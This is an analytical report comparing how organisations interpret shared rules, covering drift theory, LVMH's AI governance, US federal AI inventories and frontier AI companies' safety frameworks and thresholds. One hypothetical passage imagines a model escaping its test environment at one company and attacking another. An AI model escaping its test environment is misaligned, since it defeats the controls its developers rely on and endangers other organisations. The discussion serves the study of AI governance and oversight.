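They argue that society comes to regard certain departments, professions and procedures as signs of a well-run organisation. Organisations that adopt them gain legitimacy, which brings trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures work. But the procedures can interfere with the work, because they are general and the work varies from case to case. Different parts of society may also expect conflicting things. An organisation could refuse to adopt the procedures, admit that they do not fit the work, or promise to reform, but each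 of these would reduce its legitimacy.

Decoupling avoids the choice. Managers leave the work to professionals and do not monitor it closely. They set vague goals and count activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Inspections become ceremonial. People inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call the "logic of confidence". Much of this good faith is real, and committed staff often make things work through informal cooperation that the official rules do not mention.

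As a result, organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal policies but different practices. For AI, this would mean that companies all publish a safety framework, name thresholds and appoint a committee, while their tests and decisions have little in common. An outsider who only counted frameworks would think the companies' practices were converging.

Meyer and Rowan expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product. Customers can judge a car more easily than an education. Safety from rare disasters is even harder to judge, since a careless company may go for years without one. This gives some reason to expect decoupling in AI safety, but the 1977 article presents a theory with illustrations and does not test how often decoupling occurs. Some safety frameworks do affect companies' decisions. OpenAI, for example, delayed work on Astra because of its own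 threshold. To detect decoupling, an auditor would have to check for cases like this, where a policy held back something the company wanted to do.

### Practical drift

Practice can also move away from a rule gradually, as people find better ways to do their own jobs. Scott Snook called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The term is narrower than drift in general, which also includes changes in how reviewers judge the same evidence. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014), a psychology thesis, explains the four stages of Snook's theory.

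| Stage | How much units depend on one another | What people follow | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Heavily | Written rules | Authors write detailed rules with emergencies in mind |
| Early use | Little | Written rules | Staff find many steps unnecessary on ordinary days |
| Drift | Little | The needs of the local task | Shortcuts work well and become habits |
| Failure | Heavily | The needs of the local task | Units have to act together, and each expects the others to follow the rules |

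The third stage can last for years, because each uneventful day makes the shortcuts seem safe. After a failure, managers often respond with even more detailed rules. These fit everyday work even less well, and the cycle starts again.

Snook developed the theory to explain an accident over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Two US Air Force F-15 fighters, patrolling a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft, shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane was directing both flights. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace how several sensible adjustments combined.

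The written orders required fighters to check the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawks had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. Inside the zone, the helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for flights outside it. The commander later testified that this was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighters could have switched to an ordinary radio mode to talk to them. However, the orders required this only for aircraft on a list, and the Black Hawks were not on it.

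On the radar plane, one controller was supposed to hand aircraft over to another when they entered the zone. The crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because helicopters usually stayed near the border and two handovers seemed wasteful. On 14 April, the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The fighter pilots found two aircraft that did not return the expected friendly signals, and they had heard repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be there. The lead pilot flew past, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and did not wait for the approval the rules required.

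Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which had separated the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers had routinely skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. If Leveson's team is right, the habit mattered more than the broken terminal, which strengthens the case for drift as an explanation.

One accident cannot show how common practical drift is. The pilots gave much of the evidence while facing possible charges of negligent homicide, and their accounts changed within a week. Bisbey also notes that researchers had studied practical drift only after accidents. Such studies miss shortcuts that never cause harm or that improve on a bad rule.

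The theory suggests that AI companies' standards may diverge in procedures they rarely need to carry out together. Suppose two companies promise to warn each other about their models' dangerous hacking abilities. Company A gradually stops reporting abilities it thinks it has contained, and Company B stops reading reports that are not marked urgent. Neither change matters until a model escapes its test environment at Company A and attacks Company B, which still expects a warning.

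### Split responsibility and missing feedback

Someone with an overall view might have noticed that the adjustments over Iraq did not fit together, but the Army and the Air Force had separate chains of command that met only near the top. On the radar plane, the surveillance crew thought other controllers were responsible for identifying aircraft in the zone, while those controllers thought the surveillance crew handled unknown aircraft. According to one Air Force official, investigators identified more than 130 mistakes. With so many people involved, it was hard to hold anyone responsible. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that a court martial acquitted the only officer tried and that ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling.

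An AI company can divide responsibility in a similar way, with one team writing the threshold, another running the tests and a committee approving the release. If the testers leave doubtful results to the committee, and the committee assumes the testers have already resolved them, the company may release a model that no one has judged safe. This gap in responsibility can be wider between companies, because a developer may count on its customers to add safeguards that the customers expect the developer to have built in.

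Divergence lasts longer if the centre does not hear about it. To stay informed, the commander over Iraq flew on the Black Hawks, where the radar plane seemed to be tracking the flights well, and flew F-16 fighters, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedules. He assumed that every squadron received them, but the head of the F-16 squadron had gone out of his way to obtain them, and the F-15 squadron had not. A head office that learns about its standard mainly from its most diligent unit can make the same mistake. If the other units send only their final ratings, it cannot tell whether they have changed their tests.

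More reporting does not help if nobody acts on the reports. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often and asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Black Hawks got new radios only after the accident.

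## One rulebook inside a company or a government

LVMH and the US government both have authority over the units that apply their AI rules, but those units still interpreted the same rules differently. LVMH gave its businesses a charter and largely left them to apply it. The White House made minimum practices binding on federal agencies and required most agencies to publish lists of the AI they use.

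### How researchers studied LVMH

LVMH's charter sets out principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. It applied to every business unit, but each unit had to create its own way of complying, and in 2024 head office was still working out how to check compliance. The units ran their own data systems and chose which AI to build and use, but they shared a good deal of technology because the group had helped develop more than half of their AI systems.

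From June 2024 to May 2025, Jafari Meimandi and colleagues assessed how the units applied the principles. LVMH chose the systems and prioritized those that were widely used or high-risk, such as tools for recommending products, forecasting sales and targeting audiences. The researchers looked only at AI that LVMH had developed itself. Their conclusion refers to an assessment across more than 50 business units, but they describe working through batches of systems from selected units.

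They examined each system on nine dimensions: reliability; privacy and data governance; diversity and fairness; transparency; human interaction; societal and environmental wellbeing; accountability; compliance and lawfulness; and leadership, principles and culture. LVMH's definitions of these were still changing, so two people who answered a question about transparency may have understood the term differently.

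At first, the researchers sent out questions and then interviewed staff, including lawyers, data scientists and project leads. Midway through, they switched to collecting written answers first and following up with interviews, which let more people take part. Stanford HAI reports more than 50 interviews in total, in person and in writing. The researchers compared the answers with internal policies and project documents, and described selected systems using a standard "model card", a short summary of a model and its intended use.

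### Four kinds of variation at LVMH

Some units adopted the central guidance much more fully than others. Much of it was advisory and gave little detail, so its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone to champion it. As a result, head office had a limited view of the risks across the group.

Teams also struggled to turn principles into tests. The group had given them tools for explaining a model's output, assessing fairness and measuring environmental impact, but teams that asked which measures mattered for a particular system often got no clear answer. This helps to explain why some units tested for fairness while others tracked only performance. How well a team documented a system depended partly on how risky the team thought it was. A team that wrongly considered a system harmless might therefore leave others little evidence of the mistake.

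Practices also varied by region and business function. Countries have different expectations about consent and disclosure, and units were inconsistent in adjusting customer-facing systems to local norms. Only some teams checked how a system worked for different demographic groups. Some of this variation may be justified, though the researchers did not measure how much. Laws differ, and a sales forecast can do less harm to a customer than a system that decides whom to target.

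Finally, responsibility for AI risk was spread across strategy, legal, risk and engineering teams. High-risk projects often had no single, fixed route for taking a concern to someone with the authority to act on it. Units sometimes dealt with incidents without telling the rest of the group. Because so many systems were developed jointly, one unit could keep using a system after another had found a fault in it.

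### The ARGO framework

In response, the researchers proposed the Adaptive RAI Governance framework, or ARGO, where RAI stands for "responsible AI". It has three layers.

The first is a shared minimum for all units. Head office provides a charter, standard templates for documenting models, a checklist for identifying high-risk uses and basic legal guidance, and defines who is responsible for what. Stanford HAI says the minimum could include, for example, a written purpose for every model, human review of customer-facing AI decisions, and quarterly bias audits of recommendation systems. Head office could also apply the EU's data protection law as its minimum privacy standard worldwide, even where local law demands less.

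A central team supplies the second layer, tools and advice. It offers training, ready-made fairness tests and simple logs for reporting incidents. It builds these into the software that teams already use to develop models, so that teams are more likely to use them. It also tries out its guidelines on the group's own systems, and units can tell it when a tool does not suit them.

In the third layer, which is local, units apply the tools, monitor the risks, and check and report on themselves. A company could combine these layers with a certifiable management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

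Jafari Meimandi and colleagues expect common templates and measures to make assessments comparable across units. Suppose two LVMH brands each use AI to recommend products. If both fill in the same model card, head office can see whether either has skipped its bias audit. But ARGO also lets units choose the parts of the toolkit that suit them. One brand might test whether men and women are equally likely to buy what the system recommends, while the other might test whether it shows them equally expensive products. Both cards would record a completed audit, but head office couldn't compare the results unless it required both brands to use at least one common measure and one common test.

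The researchers had no access to code or system data, so they did not measure numerically how far LVMH's units diverged. The jointly developed systems would have suited such a measurement because several units could have rated the same system. Five of the paper's nine authors worked for LVMH, which also belongs to the Stanford programme that funded the research. These ties gave the team unusual access but made it less independent. The team presented the work to staff as a learning exercise because people who feel audited may become defensive.

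ARGO is still a proposal without a published test. Stanford HAI's January 2026 follow-up describes the framework and recommends ways to introduce it, but reports no results from units that have adopted it.

### A binding rulebook for US agencies

US federal agencies have less freedom than LVMH's businesses. In March 2024, under President Biden, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10). It required agencies to follow minimum practices when they used AI that affected the public's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

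The new memorandum encourages agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps much of its predecessor's structure. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both documents to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. The main change to classification is that a single label, "high-impact", replaces "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The rules exclude national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices.

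Each agency decides whether its use of an AI system is high-impact. A use is high-impact if the system's output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or jobs, health, or critical infrastructure. A system with human oversight can still be high-impact.

OMB also lists 15 categories of use it presumes are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can overrule the official and must give OMB the explanation on request, but the agency does not need OMB's approval.

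Suppose an agency uses AI to flag suspicious benefit claims. If staff usually stop a payment because of the flag, the AI is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If they investigate every flagged claim from scratch, it may not be. Many agencies will be somewhere in between, with staff who look at the file but rarely disagree with the AI.

### Minimum practices and waivers

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven practices:

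- Test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects the results expected in real use.
- Write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, data, costs and possible effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
- Monitor the system for poor performance and harmful effects.
- Train the people who operate it.
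- Provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
- Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
- Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

OMB sets common minimum procedures for agencies but does not specify a test, a number of trials or a passing score. Two agencies could test the same face-recognition system on different photographs, accept different error rates and both comply.

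A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, review it every year and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them, but agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

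Agencies rarely use waivers. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* examined 20 compliance plans from 2025. All but three described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed an approved waiver. After the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified a waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although it classified the tool as not high-impact.

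The number is probably small partly because agencies have an easier alternative. If an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, the seven practices are no longer mandatory. The agency does not have to show that they would be harmful or obstructive, or renew the decision each year. In the 2025 inventory, agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

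### What the public inventories contain

Anyone can look for such decisions and compare federal agencies, because most agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. LVMH's researchers, by contrast, had to ask staff how the units worked. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives all agencies the same form, with a field for whether a use is high-impact. It tells them not to withhold a use from the public merely to avoid embarrassment.

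Agencies must fill in nine further fields on risk management for each deployed high-impact use. Most are multiple-choice, such as whether the agency has tested the system before deployment. Agencies do not have to report which test they used or how the system scored, so readers can compare the steps agencies took but not how safe their systems are.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information. After the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among the agencies that had not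 posted updates.

Changes in the totals can be misleading too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the number of uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Such an increase can come from new systems or from fuller reporting. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting, not to a major change in how it used AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts growth across the government at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%, because they start from different totals for 2024.

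GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined one of these inventories, kept by the IRS, the tax agency. In June 2025, 62 of its entries had at least one quality problem. More than a quarter of the uses in the inventory had no stated benefit. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews earlier that year after staff cuts, an example of how unequal resources can make assessments less comparable.

The IRS had also left some sensitive systems out of the inventory, including several AI tools that its criminal investigators used and the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. IRS officials said they had not known that ID.me used AI. Others knew about the rules but did not realise that these covered contractors' tools.

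GAO and the IRS even disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS developed a model to select tax returns to audit for research, and two other units later used it to choose returns that seemed likely to contain violations. The IRS listed all three uses as one because their goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries so that the IRS could consider the risks of each use and decide whether it was high-impact. An agency that combines its high-impact uses will report fewer of them, which affects any comparison between agencies.

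### Different labels for similar systems

Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total, according to Brookings. In 2024 they had marked 351 as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5%. The shares in 2025 varied greatly between agencies:

| Agency | Share of uses marked high-impact, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | Under 1% (2 of nearly 450) |
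| NASA | Under 1% (1 of 425) |

The agencies do different work, so these differences do not prove divergence. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and NASA said most of its AI was still in research. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, since OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on human health. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that none of the four uses the department had marked as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 had the high-impact label in 2025.

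One of the four extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials have separated from their families. The department presumed it to be high-impact but then decided it was not, because it only picks out key facts from notices and its output is not a principal basis for decisions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such work leaves very little room for error. Both points can be true, because a tool that leaves the decision to a person can still do serious harm if that person relies on a wrong fact. Another of the four would use AI to make "the first cut at scoring" applicants' essays for health-care scholarships. The department did not even list this one as presumed high-impact.

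Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years to see whether agencies had changed their labels. Of those marked as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. Only eight moved the other way. Agencies explained more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

OMB changed the rule between the two inventories, so the lopsided numbers are not clear evidence of drift, although they are consistent with agencies becoming more lenient. It is also unclear how much the new wording mattered. According to Brookings, the earlier rule covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which sounds broader, but FedScoop describes the two definitions as relatively similar because both refer to "a principal basis".

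The clearest divergence is between two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact when the AI's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection marked such uses as high-impact, while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". OMB's phrase is "*a* principal basis", so an output can qualify even if officials also rely on other evidence. This favours Customs and Border Protection's stricter reading, although the two agencies may also have used AI in different ways. Brookings' interviews point to a similar problem at other agencies, some of which listed the same tool for several offices with different risk classifications.

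Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These may have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant is not necessarily the basis for any important decision. But the changes also exempted these systems from the minimum practices just as those became compulsory, and the new labels alone do not show whether the agencies meant to correct mistakes or avoid the requirements.

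A low count can also result from weak classification. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. In September 2026 its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggests asking the simpler question of whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Officials could answer this more consistently because they would not have to judge how much the AI influenced a person. But the minimum practices would then apply to many more systems, including some that barely affect the outcome.

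A central body can also interpret the existing words for a whole class of uses. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI is probably not high-impact when it helps to evaluate job applicants or check quality before a job offer. OMB, by contrast, lists AI as presumed high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring or pre-employment screening. Agencies that follow the advice will label their hiring systems more consistently, but if it is too lenient, they will all make the same mistake.

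## How frontier AI companies interpret the same commitments

Each AI company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul has written its own safety framework. Nobody can order these companies to change their interpretation of the commitments, whereas LVMH and the White House have authority over the units that apply their rules.

### The eight Seoul duties

The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced contains eight numbered duties. Duties I to V concern managing risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern transparency.

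| Duty | What the company promises | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess its frontier models' risks throughout their life, including before release, and to consider their abilities, their setting and how well safeguards work | Which tests to run, and when it is "appropriate" to test during training or use outsiders' results |
| II | To set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model is to them, explain how it chose them and give examples | Which risks are severe, what the thresholds measure and where they lie |
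| III | To explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use and how strong they must be |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and to continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below it | How to estimate the remaining risk |
| V | To keep improving its ability to do all this, taking account of best practice, standards and science | How much to invest and which practices are best |
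| VI | To keep to duties I–V, assign responsibilities and provide sufficient resources | Who has the final say and how much is sufficient |
| VII | To tell the public how it carries out the commitments, and to share more with trusted bodies such as its home government | What is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders help to assess its risks, its framework and its compliance | Whether any outsiders take part |

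The strictest promise, in Duty IV, is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the thresholds. But the company itself estimates the risk and sets the thresholds. The text also says, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," without specifying who should be able to do so. A company could argue that it complies if its own staff can tell, even if outsiders can't.

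The companies also promised to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025. This is the easiest promise for an outsider to check. By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve published frameworks that month. Six of the original signatories were not on the list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

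Even this gap has two possible readings. The promise to publish applied to every signatory, so the six appear to have missed the deadline. But the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company without such a model might think it had nothing to write about.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A second shared text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, appeared on 4 December 2026. King Charles had convened AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, then developed the wording with them in confidential talks. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation describes the principles as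 human values and limits "against which we might judge our choices".

Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten principles. Five bear directly on safety and control: AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design"; "prudence at the frontier is common sense"; AI must serve people and the environment; power over it should be accountable; and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The other five cover AI as an engine of human progress, the extension of the principles to the physical world, fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and better education.

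None of these headings includes a threshold or a specific test. OpenAI was prudent to pause much of its work on Astra, but a rival that released a similar model after one extra week of testing could also say it had been prudent.

Some of the notes beneath the headings are more specific. According to Thesis9, they call for human appeals against the most consequential decisions that involve AI, such as those in health or justice. If a company abolished such appeals, critics could point to a clear conflict with the principles. But the company would still have to judge which decisions are the most consequential and how much AI involvement counts. US agencies disagreed over a similar question, whether an AI system was "a principal basis" for a decision.

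News reports were already interpreting the principles differently on the day of publication. The heading on accountability requires accountability where the stakes are ultimate. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that humans must always be in control of AI because the "stakes are ultimate". This rule is much stronger because it covers every use of AI and requires control as well as accountability. A company can hold a manager accountable for an AI system that nobody controls from moment to moment.

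It is also unclear which companies have agreed to the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. But *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. OpenAI's George Osborne said the company welcomed them, which is weaker than a promise to follow them. The Seoul commitments at least let outsiders know which companies had promised to publish what, and by when.

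### Thresholds for cyberattack

Cyberattack is a good risk for comparing the frameworks because almost all of them cover it. Ten of the twelve on METR's list name it, Cohere's mentions malware, and Naver's refers to misuse in general. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also made it the subject of its first report on applying frameworks to a single risk, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

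The table compares seven companies. For Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, it shows the policies that METR described in December 2025.

| Company | What determines whether a model crosses the line for cyberattack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | What the model can do, with a High and a Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | How much expected harm the model adds |
| Meta | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario; lower levels depend on how much it helps |
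| Microsoft | A qualitative judgement of the model's ability, on a scale from low to critical |
| xAI | Scores on tests |
| G42 | Whether the model's abilities could "facilitate cybersecurity threats" |
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026, although the company still tests for hacking ability |

Taken literally, G42's short definition would cover almost any model that can write code, while Meta's highest level would exclude a very capable model if attackers could achieve the same result without it.

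OpenAI and Google DeepMind illustrate the difference between ability and added harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a High model, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and notes that it refers to "automating" cyberattacks. A model might help human hackers enormously before it could automate their work. The critique also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and in September the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had.

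Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and they too are meant to identify abilities that could lead to severe harm. But the company also has to estimate the harm. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reached the first level for biological and similar weapons if it helped attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The company updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April and introduced a lower set of "tracked" levels in some areas.

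One model can cross one kind of threshold and not the other. Suppose a model meets the ability threshold if it can attack a well-defended network from start to finish without human help, and meets the added-harm threshold if it adds at least $1 billion a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks.

Model X can carry out such attacks alone, but each attempt needs so much computing power that criminals would use it for only 200 extra attacks a year. If 10% succeed and each success causes $20 million of damage, the model adds 200 × 0.10 × $20 million = $400 million in damage a year.

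Model Y cannot complete an attack alone, but it writes convincing fraudulent emails and fixes broken malware. Criminals already make 100,000 simpler attacks a year, and the model raises their success rate from 1% to 2%, which adds 1,000 successful attacks. If each causes $1.5 million of damage, the model adds $1.5 billion of damage a year.

| | Added harm per year | Ability threshold | Added-harm threshold |
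|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | $400 million | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Model Y | $1.5 billion | Not crossed | Crossed |

In this example, a company that used the ability threshold would correctly add safeguards to Model X, and a company that used the other threshold would correctly add them to Model Y. A reader who knew only that each company had one model over its threshold could not tell which model was more dangerous.

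An ability threshold is easier to test than a harm threshold. A company can put Model X in a simulated network and see whether it gets through. To apply a harm threshold, the company has to guess how many criminals will use Model Y next year and how much the model will help them. If the success rate rose to 1.5% instead of 2%, the added harm would be $750 million and Model Y would fall below the harm threshold. But the ability threshold doesn't cover Model Y, even though Model Y does more damage than Model X.

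The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline. Suppose a rival's model already raises the criminals' success rate from 1% to 1.9%. Model Y still adds $1.5 billion compared with a world without generative AI. But if the baseline includes the rival's model, Model Y raises the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points and adds $150 million. A marginal-risk clause makes the second comparison. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases cannot change the baseline.

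One company can even have two lists of risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk levels for cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore has a threshold for manipulation in the second document but not the first.

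### What METR counted

METR's analysis looked for nine common elements in the twelve policies and recorded which policies contained each one.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on how people can use the model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
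| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that aims to bring out the model's full abilities | 7 |

Companies differ in how they interpret the promise made in Seoul not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot control. Only six of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Naver, Amazon and xAI cover only deployment, Magic and NVIDIA cover only development, and Cohere covers neither. The difference matters because a dangerous model can cause harm before deployment, for example if someone steals it or it escapes from a test.

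The totals also don't show which elements appear together. Magic and xAI have capability thresholds, but METR did not find that their policies aim to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. Without that effort, a model can appear to be below a threshold it has already crossed. Naver has conditions for halting release but no capability thresholds, so it must base a decision to halt on something else.

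A count of policies with thresholds says little about what the thresholds are, either. Several companies had a threshold for helping people without much expertise to make biological weapons, but they described those people differently:

- Anthropic considered people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.
- OpenAI referred to "novices" and defined them as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.
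- G42 referred to someone with only introductory experience of biology.
- Microsoft distinguished medium-skilled people, who might have a scientific education, from low-skilled people.

Microsoft rates a model "high" if it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful help to make a known weapon, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. OpenAI rated a model "High" if it gave a novice meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The two "high" ratings may therefore differ, depending partly on whether OpenAI's novice would count as medium-skilled or low-skilled on Microsoft's scale.

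METR warns that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially. Its table is useful for finding omissions, such as a lack of conditions for halting release, because these are clear without interpretation. When the table shows that a policy contains an element, the reader still has to find out how strong that element is.

### What SaferAI scored

The nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure the strength of the same twelve companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares them with established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It uses 65 weighted criteria, based on these practices, in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance of the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, SaferAI published a score, the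 relevant quotations, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Anthropic's policy contains all nine elements that METR looked for, so a framework can have every common element and still lack about two-thirds of what SaferAI's criteria require.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose Company A scores 80% on one criterion and 10% on another, while Company B scores 0% and 50%. With equal weights, their overall scores are 45% and 25%. A company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would score 65%. The same calculation for all twelve companies and all 65 criteria gives 51%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

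| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

AI companies could improve a great deal by copying existing practices, especially in governance. For example, the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was 0%, although Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Other industries have had such roles for decades.

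The ceiling is much lower for analysing and evaluating risks, the area that includes thresholds. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The companies cannot make their thresholds comparable by copying one another, because they would have to agree on a definition of tolerable risk that none of them has yet written down.

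Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies left themselves discretion over the most important decisions. The companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as significant as pausing development, and often left unclear who could make the final decision. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification.

### Do better documents mean safer companies?

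SaferAI scores companies on their written commitments, which the researchers acknowledge may not reflect actual practice. They also acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company that scores 34% is therefore not necessarily twice as safe as one that scores 17%.

A company's safety practices can be better or worse than its written policy. If a company keeps its policy separate from its daily work, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling predicts, a better policy may change nothing. Conversely, a reader who scored only Anthropic's framework would miss the company's tests for hacking ability.

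The choice of weights can also change which company ranks higher. In the example of Companies A and B, A scores higher when both criteria count equally. If the second criterion counts four times as much as the first, A scores 24% and B scores 40%. SaferAI publishes each score and the reasoning behind it, so critics can check such choices, although they may still disagree about the right weights.

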